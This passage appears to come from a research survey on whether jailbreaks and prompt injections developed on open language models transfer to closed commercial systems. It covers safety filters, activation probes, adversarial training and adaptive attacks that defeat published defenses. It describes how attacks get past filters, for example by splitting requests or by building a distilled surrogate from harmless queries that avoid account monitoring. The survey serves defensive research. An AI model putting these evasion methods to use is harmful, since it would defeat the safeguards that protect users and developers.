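Few of the transfer rates so far measure a closed model separately from its filters. Gray Swan asked companies to turn their filters off for its contest, and in most of the jailbreak studies a refusal could have come from either the model or a filter. An attack that transfers from an open model to a commercial one may therefore still be blocked by filters in the finished product. Developers have published some figures on how often this happens. Researchers have also tried to make the models themselves more resistant to attacks, and have tested these defenses mostly on open models.

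### How layers combine

Suppose 60% of a set of attacks succeed against a model without filters, 10% pass an input filter and 20% pass an output filter. If the three layers fail independently, 0.6 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 1.2% of the attacks get through. But the two filters may miss the same attacks. If every attack that passes the input filter also passes the output filter, the output filter adds no protection, and 0.6 × 0.1 = 6% get through, assuming the model's failures are still independent of the filters'. Other patterns of overlap would give other results from the same three rates.

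| How the failures overlap | Attacks that get through |
|---|---|
| No attack beats all three layers | 0% |
| The layers fail independently | 1.2% |
| Whatever passes the input filter also passes the output filter | 6% |
| Whatever passes the input filter also beats the model and the output filter | 10% |

A rate below 1.2% is possible because a disguise that fools a filter can also confuse the model, which then gives a useless answer.

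A company that measures how often attacks get past each layer and multiplies the rates is assuming that the layers fail independently. To find the real rate, it has to run the same attacks on the complete system. That result still applies only to the attacks tested, and someone who knows about the filters will search for attacks that beat every layer.

### Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic has published the most detail about its filters. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes classifiers made by fine-tuning language models to recognize requests and answers about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The "constitution" is the list of rules used to create their training examples. The input classifier reads the user's request, and the output classifier scores the answer after every token and stops it if the score gets too high.

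To test a prototype, Anthropic invited 405 people to look for a universal jailbreak and offered up to $15,000 for one. They spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more on ten forbidden questions. Nobody found a jailbreak that got the model to answer all ten with at least half the detail of an unguarded model, though some participants got answers to several.

Sharma and colleagues then reran a random tenth of the participants' prompts with different layers in place.

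| Configuration | Prompts that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Model without safety training | About 16% |
| Model with safety training | About 14% |
| Safety training and input filter | 2% |
| Safety training and both filters | 0.5% |

The two filters together cut the success rate about 28-fold, while safety training barely lowered it. With the filters on, the success rate was surprisingly low for a model that refuses almost nothing. The team thinks this is probably because participants had changed the meaning of their questions to get them past the filters, so the model's answers contained few harmful details.

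The prototype that provided this protection also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, far too much for a commercial product. The team therefore built a more practical version, limited to chemical weapons. It reduced the success rate of a large collection of automated jailbreaks from 86% to under 5%. It also refused an additional 0.38% of ordinary conversations, or about 19 in a sample of 5,000, and added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. Refusals increased more noticeably for questions about chemistry.

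These filters would reduce the success of a jailbreak transferred from an open model only if their constitution covered the request. Many requests in AdvBench and HarmBench do not concern weapons of this kind. For example, a filter for chemical weapons is not designed to block a request for a fake news story about a political candidate.

Outsiders can't inspect Anthropic's filters directly, but *STACK* (McKenzie, Hollinsworth et al., 2025), a study by the research group FAR.AI and UK AISI, tested attacks on an open replica of this kind of pipeline. The attacks succeeded on 71% of harmful requests when the attackers had feedback from the target, and on 33% when the attack was developed on a different pipeline.

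### Why Anthropic replaced its two filters

Anthropic later found a weakness in its own design, in which one filter checked only the input and another only the output. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that attackers could break up a request so that no part looked harmful to the input filter. They could also have the model answer in terms that looked harmless to the output filter, which checked the answer without the question.

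Such disguises do make the answers an attacker gets less accurate. Claude Opus 4 normally answered 74.2% of questions correctly on GPQA Diamond, a difficult science exam. Under two attacks of this kind, its accuracy fell to 32.3% and 49%. The gap between the two results worried the team because it suggests that attackers could find disguises that reduce accuracy less.

The team's solution was a single classifier that reads the answer together with the question. This increased the filters' compute use by 50%, so the team looked for a way to screen most of the traffic with less compute.

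It settled on activation probes. A probe is a very small classifier that reads a model's activations. In its simplest form, a linear probe, it multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds up the results:

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b

A high probe score means the model's activations resemble those it produced on harmful training examples. The model computes these activations anyway, so the probe adds almost no computation. For the open model Gemma 3 27B, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe takes about 377,000 operations per token, compared with 8 billion for a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters.

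In the final system, a probe scores every conversation with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and sends the suspicious ones, about 5.5% of traffic, to a larger classifier. The system then combines the two scores. Pairing a probe with a classifier also reduces shared blind spots. On about 7,000 exchanges from earlier attack tests, the scores of a probe and a separate classifier were less correlated than those of two separate classifiers. A probe and a classifier together also stopped more attacks than two classifiers did.

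Anthropic paid people to attack each design. An attack counts as a serious weakness in the table if it got the system to answer more than five of eight forbidden questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model gives.

| Design | Attack attempts | Serious weaknesses | Ordinary traffic refused | Relative cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output filters | 695,000 | 13 | 0.073% | 100% |
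| One filter reading the whole exchange | 226,000 | 2 | 0.038% | 150% |
| Small filter, then a larger one | 569,000 | 5 | 0.036% | 28% |
| Probe, then a larger filter | 198,000 | 1 | 0.050% | 3.5% |

The evidence that the probe-based system is more secure is weaker than the evidence that it needs much less computation. If it were no better than the original filters, participants would be expected to find about 3.7 serious weaknesses in 198,000 attempts, and they would find one or none about 12% of the time by chance. The two systems also guarded different Claude models, and Anthropic changed the rewards and questions between rounds.

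The third design shows that a bounty can miss universal jailbreaks. No participant found one that gave answers as detailed as an unguarded model's. Experts outside the program did find universal jailbreaks for the same system, although they needed automated tools and a great deal of effort.

### Probes in Gemini

Google also uses probes. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes built to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, and reports that the findings informed the probes Google has deployed in Gemini products.

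The standard linear probe averaged its scores over the whole prompt, so one harmful request in nearly a million tokens of ordinary code hardly changed the result. The team's improved probe uses the highest average score in any stretch of ten tokens. The table compares both probes with a separate copy of Gemini 2.5 Flash that the team prompted to classify requests.

| Detector | Attacks missed in long prompts | Known jailbreaks missed | New disguised attacks missed | Harmless security questions flagged |
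|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard linear probe | 99.1% | 70.5% | 47.6% | 11.4% |
| Improved probe | 3.0% | 2.4% | 42.5% | 6.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.1% | 8.7% | 20.7% | 14.1% |

The improved probe beat Flash on three of the four measures at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. Using the probe for clear cases and Flash for the uncertain 8% gave a lower overall error than using either alone, though the margins of error were wide.

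The improved probe did much worse on new disguised attacks, missing 42.5% of them, barely fewer than the standard probe. The team made these by having Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrite each attack once, without feedback from the detector. A team that had tested only known jailbreaks would have reported that the miss rate fell from 70.5% to 2.4% and concluded that it had nearly solved the problem. Kramár and colleagues state that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks, which are designed or tuned against a particular defense.

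OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models also have classifiers that read activations, so at least three large developers have built this kind of defense into or around their commercial models. But *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) reports that probes are not yet widely adopted. On their own, they are less accurate than a language model acting as a classifier, and they are practical only if a company builds them into the software that runs its model. In the paper's implementation for the open model Beam, output slowed by only 0.6% with 64 simultaneous users and an extra graphics processor for the probe.

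The method for training a probe can transfer from an open model to a closed one, but the trained probe can't, because its weights are fitted to one model's activations. An outsider who breaks a probe on Beam has therefore not tested Google's or Anthropic's probes.

### The same model with and without safeguards

A few system cards from 2026 report attacks on the same model with its safeguards on and off. OpenAI reported the largest reduction, with GPT-5.6 Sol's safeguards eventually cutting a universal jailbreak's success rate on a cybersecurity benchmark from 83% to zero.

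Safeguards have been less effective against prompt injection. VentureBeat reported figures from Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. When the model operated a computer through its graphical interface with extended thinking on, a single injection attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. Within 200 attempts, attackers succeeded in 78.6% of cases without safeguards and 57.1% with them, a reduction of about a quarter. The agent's task mattered more than the safeguards, since the same model resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment without any safeguards.

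A planted instruction is harder for a filter to recognize than a question about nerve gas. "Forward this invoice to the accountant" is a normal sentence in an email, and it is harmful only if an attacker wrote it.

Later Claude models resist injection better. The Decoder reported that injections against Claude Opus 5 as a browser agent failed in all 129 scenarios tested for Anthropic's system card. If the scenarios were a fair sample, the true success rate could still be as high as 2%. On a more general test by Gray Swan that allowed 15 attempts, the success rate was 2.0% for Opus 5, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8.

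The same test gave 2.6% for Claude Mythos 5 and 2.8% for Claude Fable 5. Anthropic releases models of this class in two forms, and the Fable form has additional safeguards for areas such as biology and cybersecurity. These safeguards are not meant to stop prompt injection and apparently made no difference to it, though the test may have run on both models without them.

How often a filter refuses harmless requests depends partly on the company, because the classifier gives each request a score and the company decides how high a score to allow. Anthropic says it set a wider safety margin for Fable 5 than for earlier models and accepted that the filters would block more harmless requests. A success rate measured on Fable 5 at launch therefore reflects the threshold Anthropic chose as well as how well the classifier works.

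Outside testers can also misjudge which part of a layered system they have broken. SecurityWeek reported that Anthropic disputed a researcher's claim to have jailbroken Fable 5, partly because some of the outputs had not come from Fable 5. A tester who doesn't realize that an answer came from Fable 5's older fallback model may wrongly conclude that the attack worked on Fable 5.

### Training a model to resist

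Filters leave the model itself unchanged. Adversarial training changes the model by including attacks in its training data, together with the responses it should have given. In the most thorough version, the developer searches for the worst attack on the current model at every step of training, then adjusts the weights to resist it:

choose the weights that minimize the average, over all examples, of (the highest loss that any allowed attack can cause)

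The search inside the parentheses makes this computationally demanding. It takes a few gradient steps for an image, but a single GCG search for text can involve 256,000 candidate prompts. Developers of defenses for language models have therefore often trained models on attacks collected or generated in advance, and a model can learn to recognize those attacks without becoming resistant to others.

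Meta's SecAlign is a defense of this kind against prompt injection. The agent's software labels each piece of text as a trusted instruction or as untrusted data, and training teaches the model to ignore any instructions in the data. In one example from Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-SecAlign*, a user asks for a recipe for the dish named in the data. The data contains the word "Omelette" and a stray question about the origins of yoga. The preferred answer is a recipe, and the rejected answer is about yoga. Training then widens the gap between the two:

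loss = −log σ(β × [log(p_new/p_old) for the preferred answer − log(p_new/p_old) for the rejected answer])

Here p_old and p_new are the probabilities of an answer before and after the change in weights, β sets the strength of the training, and σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss falls when the recipe becomes more likely relative to the answer about yoga.

Chen and colleagues applied the original SecAlign training to the open model Llama 3.3 70B and tested it on the agent benchmark AgentDojo. None of the injections worked, partly because the agent now did very little. It completed only 6.2% of its ordinary tasks, compared with 59.8% before the training. Every training example had placed the injection at the end of the data, so the model had learned to ignore whatever instruction came last, which was often the user's own request.

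The improved version, Meta-SecAlign, varies the position of the injection and uses the model's own answers as training examples. With this version, the agent completed 84.5% of its tasks and still performed very well under attack, with one exception.

| Test | Attack | Llama 3.3 70B | Meta-SecAlign-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| WASP (web browsing) | Fixed list | 2.4% | 0% |
| AgentDojo | Fixed list | 14.7% | 1.9% |
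| InjecAgent (tool use) | Fixed list | 53.8% | 0.5% |
| AlpacaFarm (simple instructions) | GCG run on the model itself | 98.1% | 47.1% |

OpenAI and Google also train their models to give less weight to instructions in tool outputs, and their commercial systems have other, proprietary defenses, so comparisons with Meta-SecAlign are rough. On the fixed attacks in AgentDojo, Meta-SecAlign-70B did about as well as Gemini 3 Pro (2.3% attack success) and slightly worse than GPT-5 (0.2%). On SEP, a benchmark of simpler injections outside agent tasks, it seemed far better than either. Injections worked on it 4.0% of the time, compared with 52.6% for GPT-5 and 74.6% for Gemini 3 Pro.

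### SecAlign in the 2026 contest

In Gray Swan's second contest, participants attacked Meta's model, under the name SecAlign-70B, and could adjust their attacks to its responses. The model did much worse than the benchmarks would suggest. Dziemian and colleagues group it with the open models, which they describe as generally less robust, and report that attacks succeeded notably less often on the GPT and Claude models than on the others. GPT-5 was thus more robust than SecAlign-70B, the reverse of their ranking on SEP.

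For its re-run, Gray Swan kept 217 successful attacks on SecAlign-70B, with at most nine from any scenario. Participants must therefore have broken the model in at least 25 of the 33 scenarios, out of 41 in the contest, that were open to models that cannot read images. Gray Swan also kept 211 attacks on Kimi K2 Thinking, a general-purpose open model that could not attempt the screenshot scenarios either.

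The trained model had an attack success rate of 0% to 2% on three agent benchmarks, yet it was vulnerable in most of the situations where people tried to hijack it in the contest. This does not prove that the training was useless, because the contest did not include an undefended Llama 3.3 70B, which might have done worse. The 1.9% from AgentDojo also can't be compared directly with a contest success rate, because the contest counted every failed attempt and required the agent to conceal the attack.

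### Published defenses under adaptive attack

SecAlign's result was typical. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) retested 12 published defenses against jailbreaks and prompt injection, most of which had reported attack success rates near zero. The defenses included special instructions in the prompt, training on known attacks, filters, and tests that rely on information hidden from the attacker. The team adapted its attacks to each defense, using automated methods and a contest with more than 500 participants. Most of the defenses failed more than 90% of the time.

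One of them was Meta-SecAlign. An adaptive search succeeded against it 96% of the time on AgentDojo, where Meta had reported an attack success rate of about 2%. Chen and colleagues now cite this result and acknowledge that their model remains vulnerable to strong adaptive attacks. Circuit Breakers, a defense that trains a model to resist jailbreaks, failed 100% of the time.

Nasr and colleagues also broke a closed commercial defense, Google's Model Armor. Their attack succeeded more than 90% of the time against this filter, which was guarding Gemini 2.5 Pro, and about as often against two open filters. Against a fourth filter, the open PIGuard, it succeeded 71% of the time. Keeping a filter's weights secret therefore did not make it noticeably harder to beat. The attacks still got through when the team combined several filters. The calculation that gives 1.2% no longer applies once an attacker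 can search for inputs that pass every layer.

The team gave its attackers plenty of computing power, and the automated search against the filters received each filter's confidence score as well as its decision. A customer of a commercial assistant usually gets neither the score nor unlimited attempts. The filters in the study were mostly small classifiers, unlike the fine-tuned Claude models in Anthropic's system. The 90% failure rate for Model Armor is therefore not a reliable estimate for every commercial filter.

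A defense deserves less credit if it hasn't been tested against strong attacks adapted to it. Twelve teams had evidence that their defenses worked, but in nearly every case it came from attacks that were too weak or not adapted to the defense. A company that reports a low success rate on a fixed list of attacks is offering the same kind of evidence, and outsiders can't check it because of the company's secrecy. Anthropic's filters have stronger support because people who knew how they worked spent thousands of hours trying to beat them for money. Those tests covered only weapons-related questions put to a chatbot, so they don't provide similar evidence about an agent that reads a stranger's email.

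## What predicts whether a finding transfers

Findings from open models have held up on commercial systems in some of the seven bodies of evidence but failed in others. The table shows one result from each.

| Case | What researchers moved | From → to | Success on the source | Success on the target | Kind of transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altered images | O-Attack misdescription images | Three open CLIP encoders → GPT-5.4 | Not measured (the encoders write no descriptions) | 77.2% | Replay |
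| Optimized suffixes | Prompt injections made with GCG | Qwen3-4B → GPT-5 | 61.3% | Under 2% | Replay |
| Readable jailbreaks | AGR prompts | Qwen3-8B → o4-mini | 96.0% | 64.0% | Replay |
| Injection contest | Human-written injections | Qwen3 VL 235B → Claude Opus 4.5 | 50% or more | 0% | Replay |
| Poisoned pretraining data | The finding that 250 documents plant a backdoor | Research models up to 13B → commercial models | Held at all four sizes | Not measured | Pattern |
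| Extraction | Prompting with random snippets | LLaMA 65B → ChatGPT | 0.789% of output | 0.02% of output | Method |
| Defenses | Adaptive attacks on filters | Two open filters → Google's Model Armor | Roughly 90% | Over 90% | Method |

The success rates measure different things. For example, the extraction row gives a share of the model's output, while the suffix row covers only injections that had already worked at least once on Qwen3-4B. Still, the differences are large enough to need an explanation, and secrecy about the weights explains them poorly. The altered images and the filter attacks succeeded on closed targets, and in the contest's re-run, one closed model was 20 times as vulnerable as another. Two research teams have looked for an explanation inside the models.

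### Attacks on the input and attacks on the representation

In *Understanding Adversarial Transfer Across Modalities* (2026), Gupta and colleagues argue that whether an attack transfers depends on where it acts. An attack on the input changes something that both models receive, such as the words of a prompt. An attack on the representation changes the activations inside one model, and another model may use the same positions for different information. They offer this distinction to explain why altered images transfer between image classifiers and text jailbreaks transfer between language models, yet image jailbreaks had failed to transfer between models that read both images and text.

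Suppose two networks each summarize a photograph with two internal numbers, one for how furry the animal is and one for how large. Both use the furriness number as their "cat" score, but the first network stores it in position 1 and the second stores it in position 2. Their scores match on every photograph. Editing a photograph to make the animal furrier raises both scores equally, but adding 5 to position 1 inside each network raises the first score by 5 and leaves the second unchanged.

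The general version works the same way. Let φ(x) be the list of H internal numbers that the first network computes for an input x, and let w be the weights it uses to turn them into a score:

first network: w · φ(x)

The second network holds the same list after a rotation, Qᵀ, and its weights are rotated to match. Rotating both lists in the same way leaves their product unchanged, so the two networks always agree:

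second network: (Qᵀw) · (Qᵀφ(x)) = w · φ(x)

An attacker now adds a small list of numbers, δ, to the internal numbers of the first network. For a given size, the most effective δ points in the same direction as w. When the attacker adds the same δ inside the second network, the share of the effect that survives is

R = (w · Qw) / ‖w‖²

which is the cosine of the angle between w and a rotated copy of itself. If the rotation is random, the copy points in a random direction, and in thousands of dimensions two random directions are almost always close to perpendicular. R therefore averages zero, and its expected size is about √(2/(πH)). For a model with 4,096 internal numbers per token, a common width for models of 7 or 8 billion parameters, that is √(2/(π × 4,096)), or 1.2% of the original effect. Half the time, even this remnant pushes the score in the wrong direction. The chance that as much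 as 10% of the effect survives, in either direction, is below three in a billion.

The proof shows that two models can behave identically without sharing a weakness to this kind of attack. It assumes that the models differ by random rotations, and Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that real networks differ in more complicated ways.

They therefore ran experiments on real language models with soft prompts, which are lists of numbers that an attacker inserts in place of the embeddings of a model's first tokens. Soft prompts that jailbroke one model failed on independently developed models of the same width. The team then fine-tuned one 3-billion-parameter Llama model on three different datasets and saved copies along the way, which gave 13 close relatives. Many soft prompts worked as well on a relative as on the model they were made for. The average cosine similarity between two relatives' activations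 was above 0.9, compared with less than 0.05 for independently developed models. This evidence is weaker because the attack's success on its own source model varied widely from run to run.

The team also tried a second similarity measure, CKA, which ignores rotations. The related models all scored above 0.99, but some pairs of unrelated models scored as high as 0.99. This is expected from the derivation, because two models can organize information the same way but store it in different positions, and a soft prompt depends on the positions.

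### Images that transferred anyway

Customers cannot send a soft prompt to GPT-5, because its interface accepts text and pictures but not activations. The account still matters for commercial systems because of the pictures. Every model reads the same text, but a picture reaches the language model through a connector that each developer trains separately. Gupta and colleagues argue that an altered picture therefore behaves like an attack on the representation, since each connector turns the same pixels into differently arranged numbers. When they bypassed the connector and directly optimized the numbers it would normally produce, the image jailbreaks did transfer.

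This fits the failures that Schaeffer and colleagues found, including the exception for nearly identical models, but not the misdescription attacks. O-Attack's images also pass through each company's own vision component, yet they misled four closed models from different companies about 80% of the time. UltraBreak's image jailbreak is a smaller exception.

Gupta's team listed three ways in which earlier exceptions differed from the failed attacks. Some made meaningful changes to the picture, some provoked generally toxic text instead of obedience to a request, and some used an image made for one specific case. The team could not say which difference was decisive. The M-Attack results favor the first, since its images worked better when the changes formed shapes from the decoy. Any model that can recognize geese can recognize a goose-like shape, wherever it stores that information.

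Commercial vision components may also resemble the open CLIP encoders more than their connectors resemble one another, perhaps because developers trained them on similar captioned pictures, but companies publish too little for outsiders to check. Either way, the division between text and pictures is too coarse to predict transfer. An altered picture can work by creating something that other models also recognize or by exploiting the arrangement of numbers in one model, and we can't tell which from the theory without testing the picture on an unrelated model.

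### Similarity between language models

According to the theory, text jailbreaks can transfer because they act on a shared input, but the theory doesn't predict which ones will transfer or between which models. Angell, Brinkmann and He (2026) looked for predictors of transfer across 20 models and 33 jailbreak methods in *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations*.

They needed a measure of similarity that would work for models of different widths and with different tokenizers. They ran about 10,000 harmless prompts through each model and recorded the activations at the last token, at a layer between the middle and the end of the network. For each prompt, they found its 100 nearest neighbors, the other prompts with the most similar activations. They then checked how far two models agreed about which prompts belong together:

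similarity = average over all prompts of (neighbors that appear on both models' lists ÷ 100)

If two models place the same 40 cooking questions near a question about boiling eggs but disagree about the other 60 neighbors, that prompt contributes 0.4 to the score. Two random lists would overlap by only about 0.01. Like CKA, this measure does not depend on where a model stores its information.

The team applied the 33 methods to 313 harmful requests from the full StrongREJECT set, which gave more than 10,000 prompts. It sent each prompt ten times to each of 20 models and had an AI judge score the replies, about two million in total. The models came from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families and had between 500 million and 70 billion parameters. All 20 had to be open because the similarity measure requires a model's activations. Outsiders can't see GPT-5's activations, so they can't calculate how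 similar an open model is to it.

Two factors predicted transfer: the jailbreak's strength on the source model, meaning how consistently it produced harmful replies there, and the similarity of the two models. In a talk about the work, Angell (2026) described the correlation with similarity as loose across all pairs and tighter among models with at least 14 billion parameters. No highly similar pair had low transfer. But models from the same family were the most similar, so shared training data or safety training could account for part of the correlation.

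For nearly one prompt in five, ten replies from the same model received scores ranging from the lowest possible to the highest. A single reply is therefore a poor measure of a jailbreak's strength.

A listener at the talk objected to measuring similarity on harmless prompts, because a Llama model would represent ordinary questions in nearly the same way before and after refusal training, yet respond very differently to harmful ones. Angell replied that harmless prompts make for a harder test, so a correlation found with them is stronger evidence. This addresses the concern that the measure was chosen to favor the hypothesis, but not the listener's example. Such a measure might also have rated Meta's versions of Llama 3.1 405B from before and after chat training as very similar, though they differed greatly in how much of a book they would recite.

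### Raising the similarity on purpose

A correlation could arise because some third factor makes models both similar and vulnerable to the same prompts. To test for causation, Angell and colleagues used distillation, training one model (the student) on the answers of another (the teacher) from a different family. The student made one pass through the teacher's answers, all of which were to harmless prompts. Because fine-tuning tends to erode a model's safeguards, they mixed in refusals that the student had written.

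Distillation made the student model more similar to its teacher in three pairs of models. Similarity rose from 0.28 to 0.42 when Gemma 2 27B was distilled into Qwen2.5 14B, and by 0.10 to 0.12 in the other two pairs. Most of the rise came early in training. Distillation within one family, from an 8-billion-parameter Llama to a 3-billion-parameter one, had almost no effect on similarity, perhaps because the two models already had so much in common.

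The team then took the jailbreaks that worked consistently on each student and measured how often they worked on its teacher. With the 33 fixed methods, transfer increased in all three pairs, though only slightly in the smaller ones. It increased more when the team used GCG to make new suffixes on each student. Suffixes made on a distilled student transferred better than suffixes made on the same student before distillation, at every threshold the team used for counting a suffix as strong. The gain was marginal in the smallest pair and more than half of the original rate in the largest.

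The distillation experiment is better evidence than the correlation, but distillation changes more than how similar the two models are. The student may also have picked up the teacher's style of answering or its tendency to refuse. One role-play jailbreak worked on nearly 90% of requests to Qwen2.5 7B, but far less often after the model had learned from Llama 3.1 8B, which resists it. When a listener asked whether the resistance came from Llama or whether any additional training would have had the same effect, Angell did not think the evidence could separate the two. It is also unclear whether changes in transfer depend on the particular teacher, and training a second copy of each student on an unrelated teacher would help settle this. The size of the effect is uncertain too, because the experiment used only three pairs and one training setup.

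### Open models trained on a closed model's answers

If distillation from an open teacher makes a student a better surrogate for that teacher, then distillation from a closed one should too. Zou's team had already used this idea to explain why suffixes made on Vicuna, a partial imitation of ChatGPT, worked on the GPT models. *PAL* (2024), which presents an attack guided by an open surrogate, argues more generally that many open models are in effect distilled from the commercial models that an attacker wants to target.

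Researchers have tested parts of this hypothesis. Angell's experiment is the most direct test, but it used open models as teachers. Zou's team reported that suffixes made on LLaMA models fine-tuned on Claude's answers worked better, on average, against a group of black-box models than suffixes made on other surrogates. The average does not show whether the gain was on Claude, as the hypothesis requires, or on all the targets alike. *PAL* applies the idea to proprietary models through an optional step that fine-tunes the surrogate on the target's outputs.

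Other results from commercial models weaken the argument that Vicuna's suffixes transferred to GPT-3.5 because Vicuna imitated ChatGPT. Suffixes made on Vicuna worked nearly as often on Google's PaLM-2, which Vicuna did not imitate, although PaLM-2 had more chances to fail on each prompt. Later suffixes made on Llama 2 and Llama 3, which Meta did not train to imitate ChatGPT, also worked on about half of requests to GPT-3.5 Turbo, so GPT-3.5 may simply have been easy to break.

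In a convincing test, researchers would train one copy of an open model on answers from GPT and another on the same number of answers from Claude, then try the attacks developed on each copy against both GPT and Claude. If the hypothesis is right, each copy's attacks should work best on the model that supplied its training answers. An overall improvement on both targets would mean only that the extra training had made the copies better surrogates in general.

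Distillation can also make a surrogate less useful by weakening its safeguards. In *Black-Box Behavioral Distillation Breaks Safety Alignment in Medical LLMs* (2025), a distilled medical model gave unsafe replies to 65% of a set of harmful prompts, compared with 48% for the base Llama 3 model and 49% for the medical model Meditron-7B. Angell's team found that without the added refusals, distillation destroyed the student's safeguards. An attack on such a surrogate may succeed only because its safeguards were weakened, and then there is no reason to expect it to work on the target.

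If the hypothesis holds, an attacker could prepare a surrogate with a few thousand harmless questions that account monitoring would not flag. Angell and colleagues conclude that developers should rely more on external safeguards such as Anthropic's classifiers, because refusals trained into a model's weights remain vulnerable to this attack.

### Shared ancestry

The predictor with the most consistent support across these cases is whether the target was made from the surrogate's own weights. Tan and colleagues found that suffixes often transferred to fine-tuned descendants. Schaeffer's image jailbreaks and Gupta's soft prompts transferred only between closely related models. *Snare* reported an exception, though its own defense may have caused it.

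A shared developer or model family is a weaker predictor of transfer. Attack suffixes did not transfer between two sizes of Llama 2. GCG injections made on a small Qwen model worked much better on larger Qwen models than on other companies' models, but the partly readable prompts in *JailBound* showed almost no such advantage. Both results may be right if gibberish text like GCG's depends more on the details of a particular model than readable text does.

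### A robust source and a strong attack

Attacks found on robust models transferred better in both Gray Swan contests, and optimized suffixes showed a similar asymmetry between Llama and Qwen. This is probably because crude attacks fail on robust models, as Dziemian's team suggested.

Of the searches Lian and colleagues ran, the one that did best on GPT-5 used Vicuna-7B, an old model with weak safety training. One advantage of a weak model is that a search on it finds many working attacks, whereas the GCG search method found few on the more robust open models. A few of those many attacks can then transfer to other models, as long as the search doesn't settle on phrases that work only on the weak model.

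The evidence on whether stronger attacks transfer better conflicts more directly. Angell's team found that jailbreaks that were stronger on the source model did transfer better. But in *JailBound*, the strongest prompts on the source model did worse on every other model, and Zou's suffixes transferred less well once the search ran too long. The JailBound and Zou teams both suspected overfitting.

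The difference may lie in how the attacks were made. Most of Angell's 33 methods were fixed in advance rather than tuned to the model being tested, so success on one model was a fair measure of the method's strength. When a search has tuned a prompt to one model, a high score on that model also reflects how closely the prompt fits it. The prompt's strength is then a reliable sign of transfer only if the researcher measures it on a model the search did not use.

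### Readable and token-level attacks

About two-thirds of AGR's readable prompts that had worked on Qwen3-8B also worked on o4-mini, compared with about a tenth of GCG's. Similarly, Angell and colleagues found that jailbreaks that give the model a persona transferred often, while those that disguise the request with a cipher transferred far less. They suggest that jailbreaks in ordinary language exploit representations that models share, while ciphers exploit quirks of particular models.

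Differences in ability could also explain the cipher result. A model has to decode a disguised request before it can comply, and in Angell's example a model misunderstood the request and returned harmless advice. A large commercial model might decode a request that a small open one cannot. Tests on small open models would then underestimate the risk from ciphers on closed systems, which is the opposite of the usual error.

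Readability gave the contest's human-written injections no clear advantage, since those found on Qwen3 VL almost never worked on the strongest closed models.

The transfer of optimized suffixes is also partly predictable. *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* examined the refusal direction, the direction in which a model's activations shift when it is about to refuse. Transfer depended on how strongly the request alone activated that direction and how far the suffix pushed the activations away from it. Shifts in other directions also mattered, but similarity in meaning between two requests only weakly predicted transfer. The same suffix can therefore have a high transfer rate on one list of requests and a low rate on another just because the requests on the second list provoke firmer refusals.

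### Feedback from the target

Attacks that used the target's responses did better than replay in almost every case where researchers could compare the two. *Adversarial Reasoning at Jailbreaking Time* (2025) used open surrogates to guide a search for jailbreaks. With one attempt at the target, the attacks succeeded 2% to 4% of the time on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 28% to 42% on GPT-4o, depending on the surrogate. In the multi-shot version, a judge checked candidates against the target itself, and success rose to 10% to 36% on Claude and 78% to 94% on GPT-4o. The best result on Claude came from averaging the guidance of several surrogates.

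Part of that gain comes from having more attempts. The benefit also varies with the target. Direct search against GPT-5 acting as an agent still had a low success rate, but a method developed on ChatGPT recovered 150 times as much memorized text as the standard method.

### The age of the target

Newer models have often been harder to break. GCG suffixes worked far less often on GPT-4 than on GPT-3.5 Turbo, and several older methods that broke GPT-4.1 failed on GPT-5. Two exceptions are *JailBound*'s result on GPT-5.1 and M-Attack's result on Claude Sonnet 4.6.

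Tests with published attacks favor newer models because their developers have had time to train against those attacks. The newer O-Attack, for example, did far better on GPT-5.4 than M-Attack, although both use the same open encoders. Newer models also tend to differ from older ones in size, safety training and filters, and companies rarely disclose which of these they changed. A drop in transfer from one version to the next could come from any of these differences, and only some of them would also stop an unpublished attack.

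## What an outside researcher can credibly claim

A researcher who knows what tends to predict transfer still has to test the closed system itself. How much they can then claim depends on the kind of test. The sample sentences below describe an invented assistant, X.

| Evidence | Strongest claim | Sample sentence | Overclaim to avoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests on open models only | The named models have the weakness, and closed ones may share it | "The attack succeeded on 124 of 200 requests to three open models. We tested no commercial system." | "Commercial assistants are vulnerable." |
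| Replay through a closed interface | These particular inputs work, or fail, on one version | "Of 200 inputs that worked on the open model, 14 worked on X-2 through its API on March 3. The plain requests worked twice." | "X-2 resists this kind of attack." |
| Method rerun through a closed interface | An attacker with a stated number of queries can find working inputs | "With up to 100 queries per request, the method found a working input for 31 of 100 requests." | "The attack works 31% of the time." |
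| Test of the full consumer product | A customer with this kind of account could have got this result on that date | "Using one paid account and default settings, we got harmful answers to 3 of 100 requests in the X app." | "The model refuses 97% of harmful requests." |
| Test with access granted by the developer | How much protection comes from the model and how much from the safeguards | "The attack succeeded on 45 of 100 requests with the filters off and 2 with them on. The developer reviewed this paper." | "X's customers face a 45% success rate." |

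These tests can't be ranked from weakest to strongest. The consumer app is closest to what customers use, but a refusal there could come from the model, a filter or a restriction on the tester's account. A developer can give researchers access that lets them tell these causes apart, but the version it provides may be one that no customer uses.

One verified success proves that an attack can work on the version tested. A failure proves much less, because another method may succeed, as one did in extracting memorized text from ChatGPT. A team needs many attempts to show that an attack rarely works.

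### How much a run of failures shows

Suppose a team makes 50 independent attempts and none succeeds. If the true success rate is p, the chance of 50 failures is (1 − p)⁵⁰. The highest rate still compatible with the result at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/50) = 5.8%

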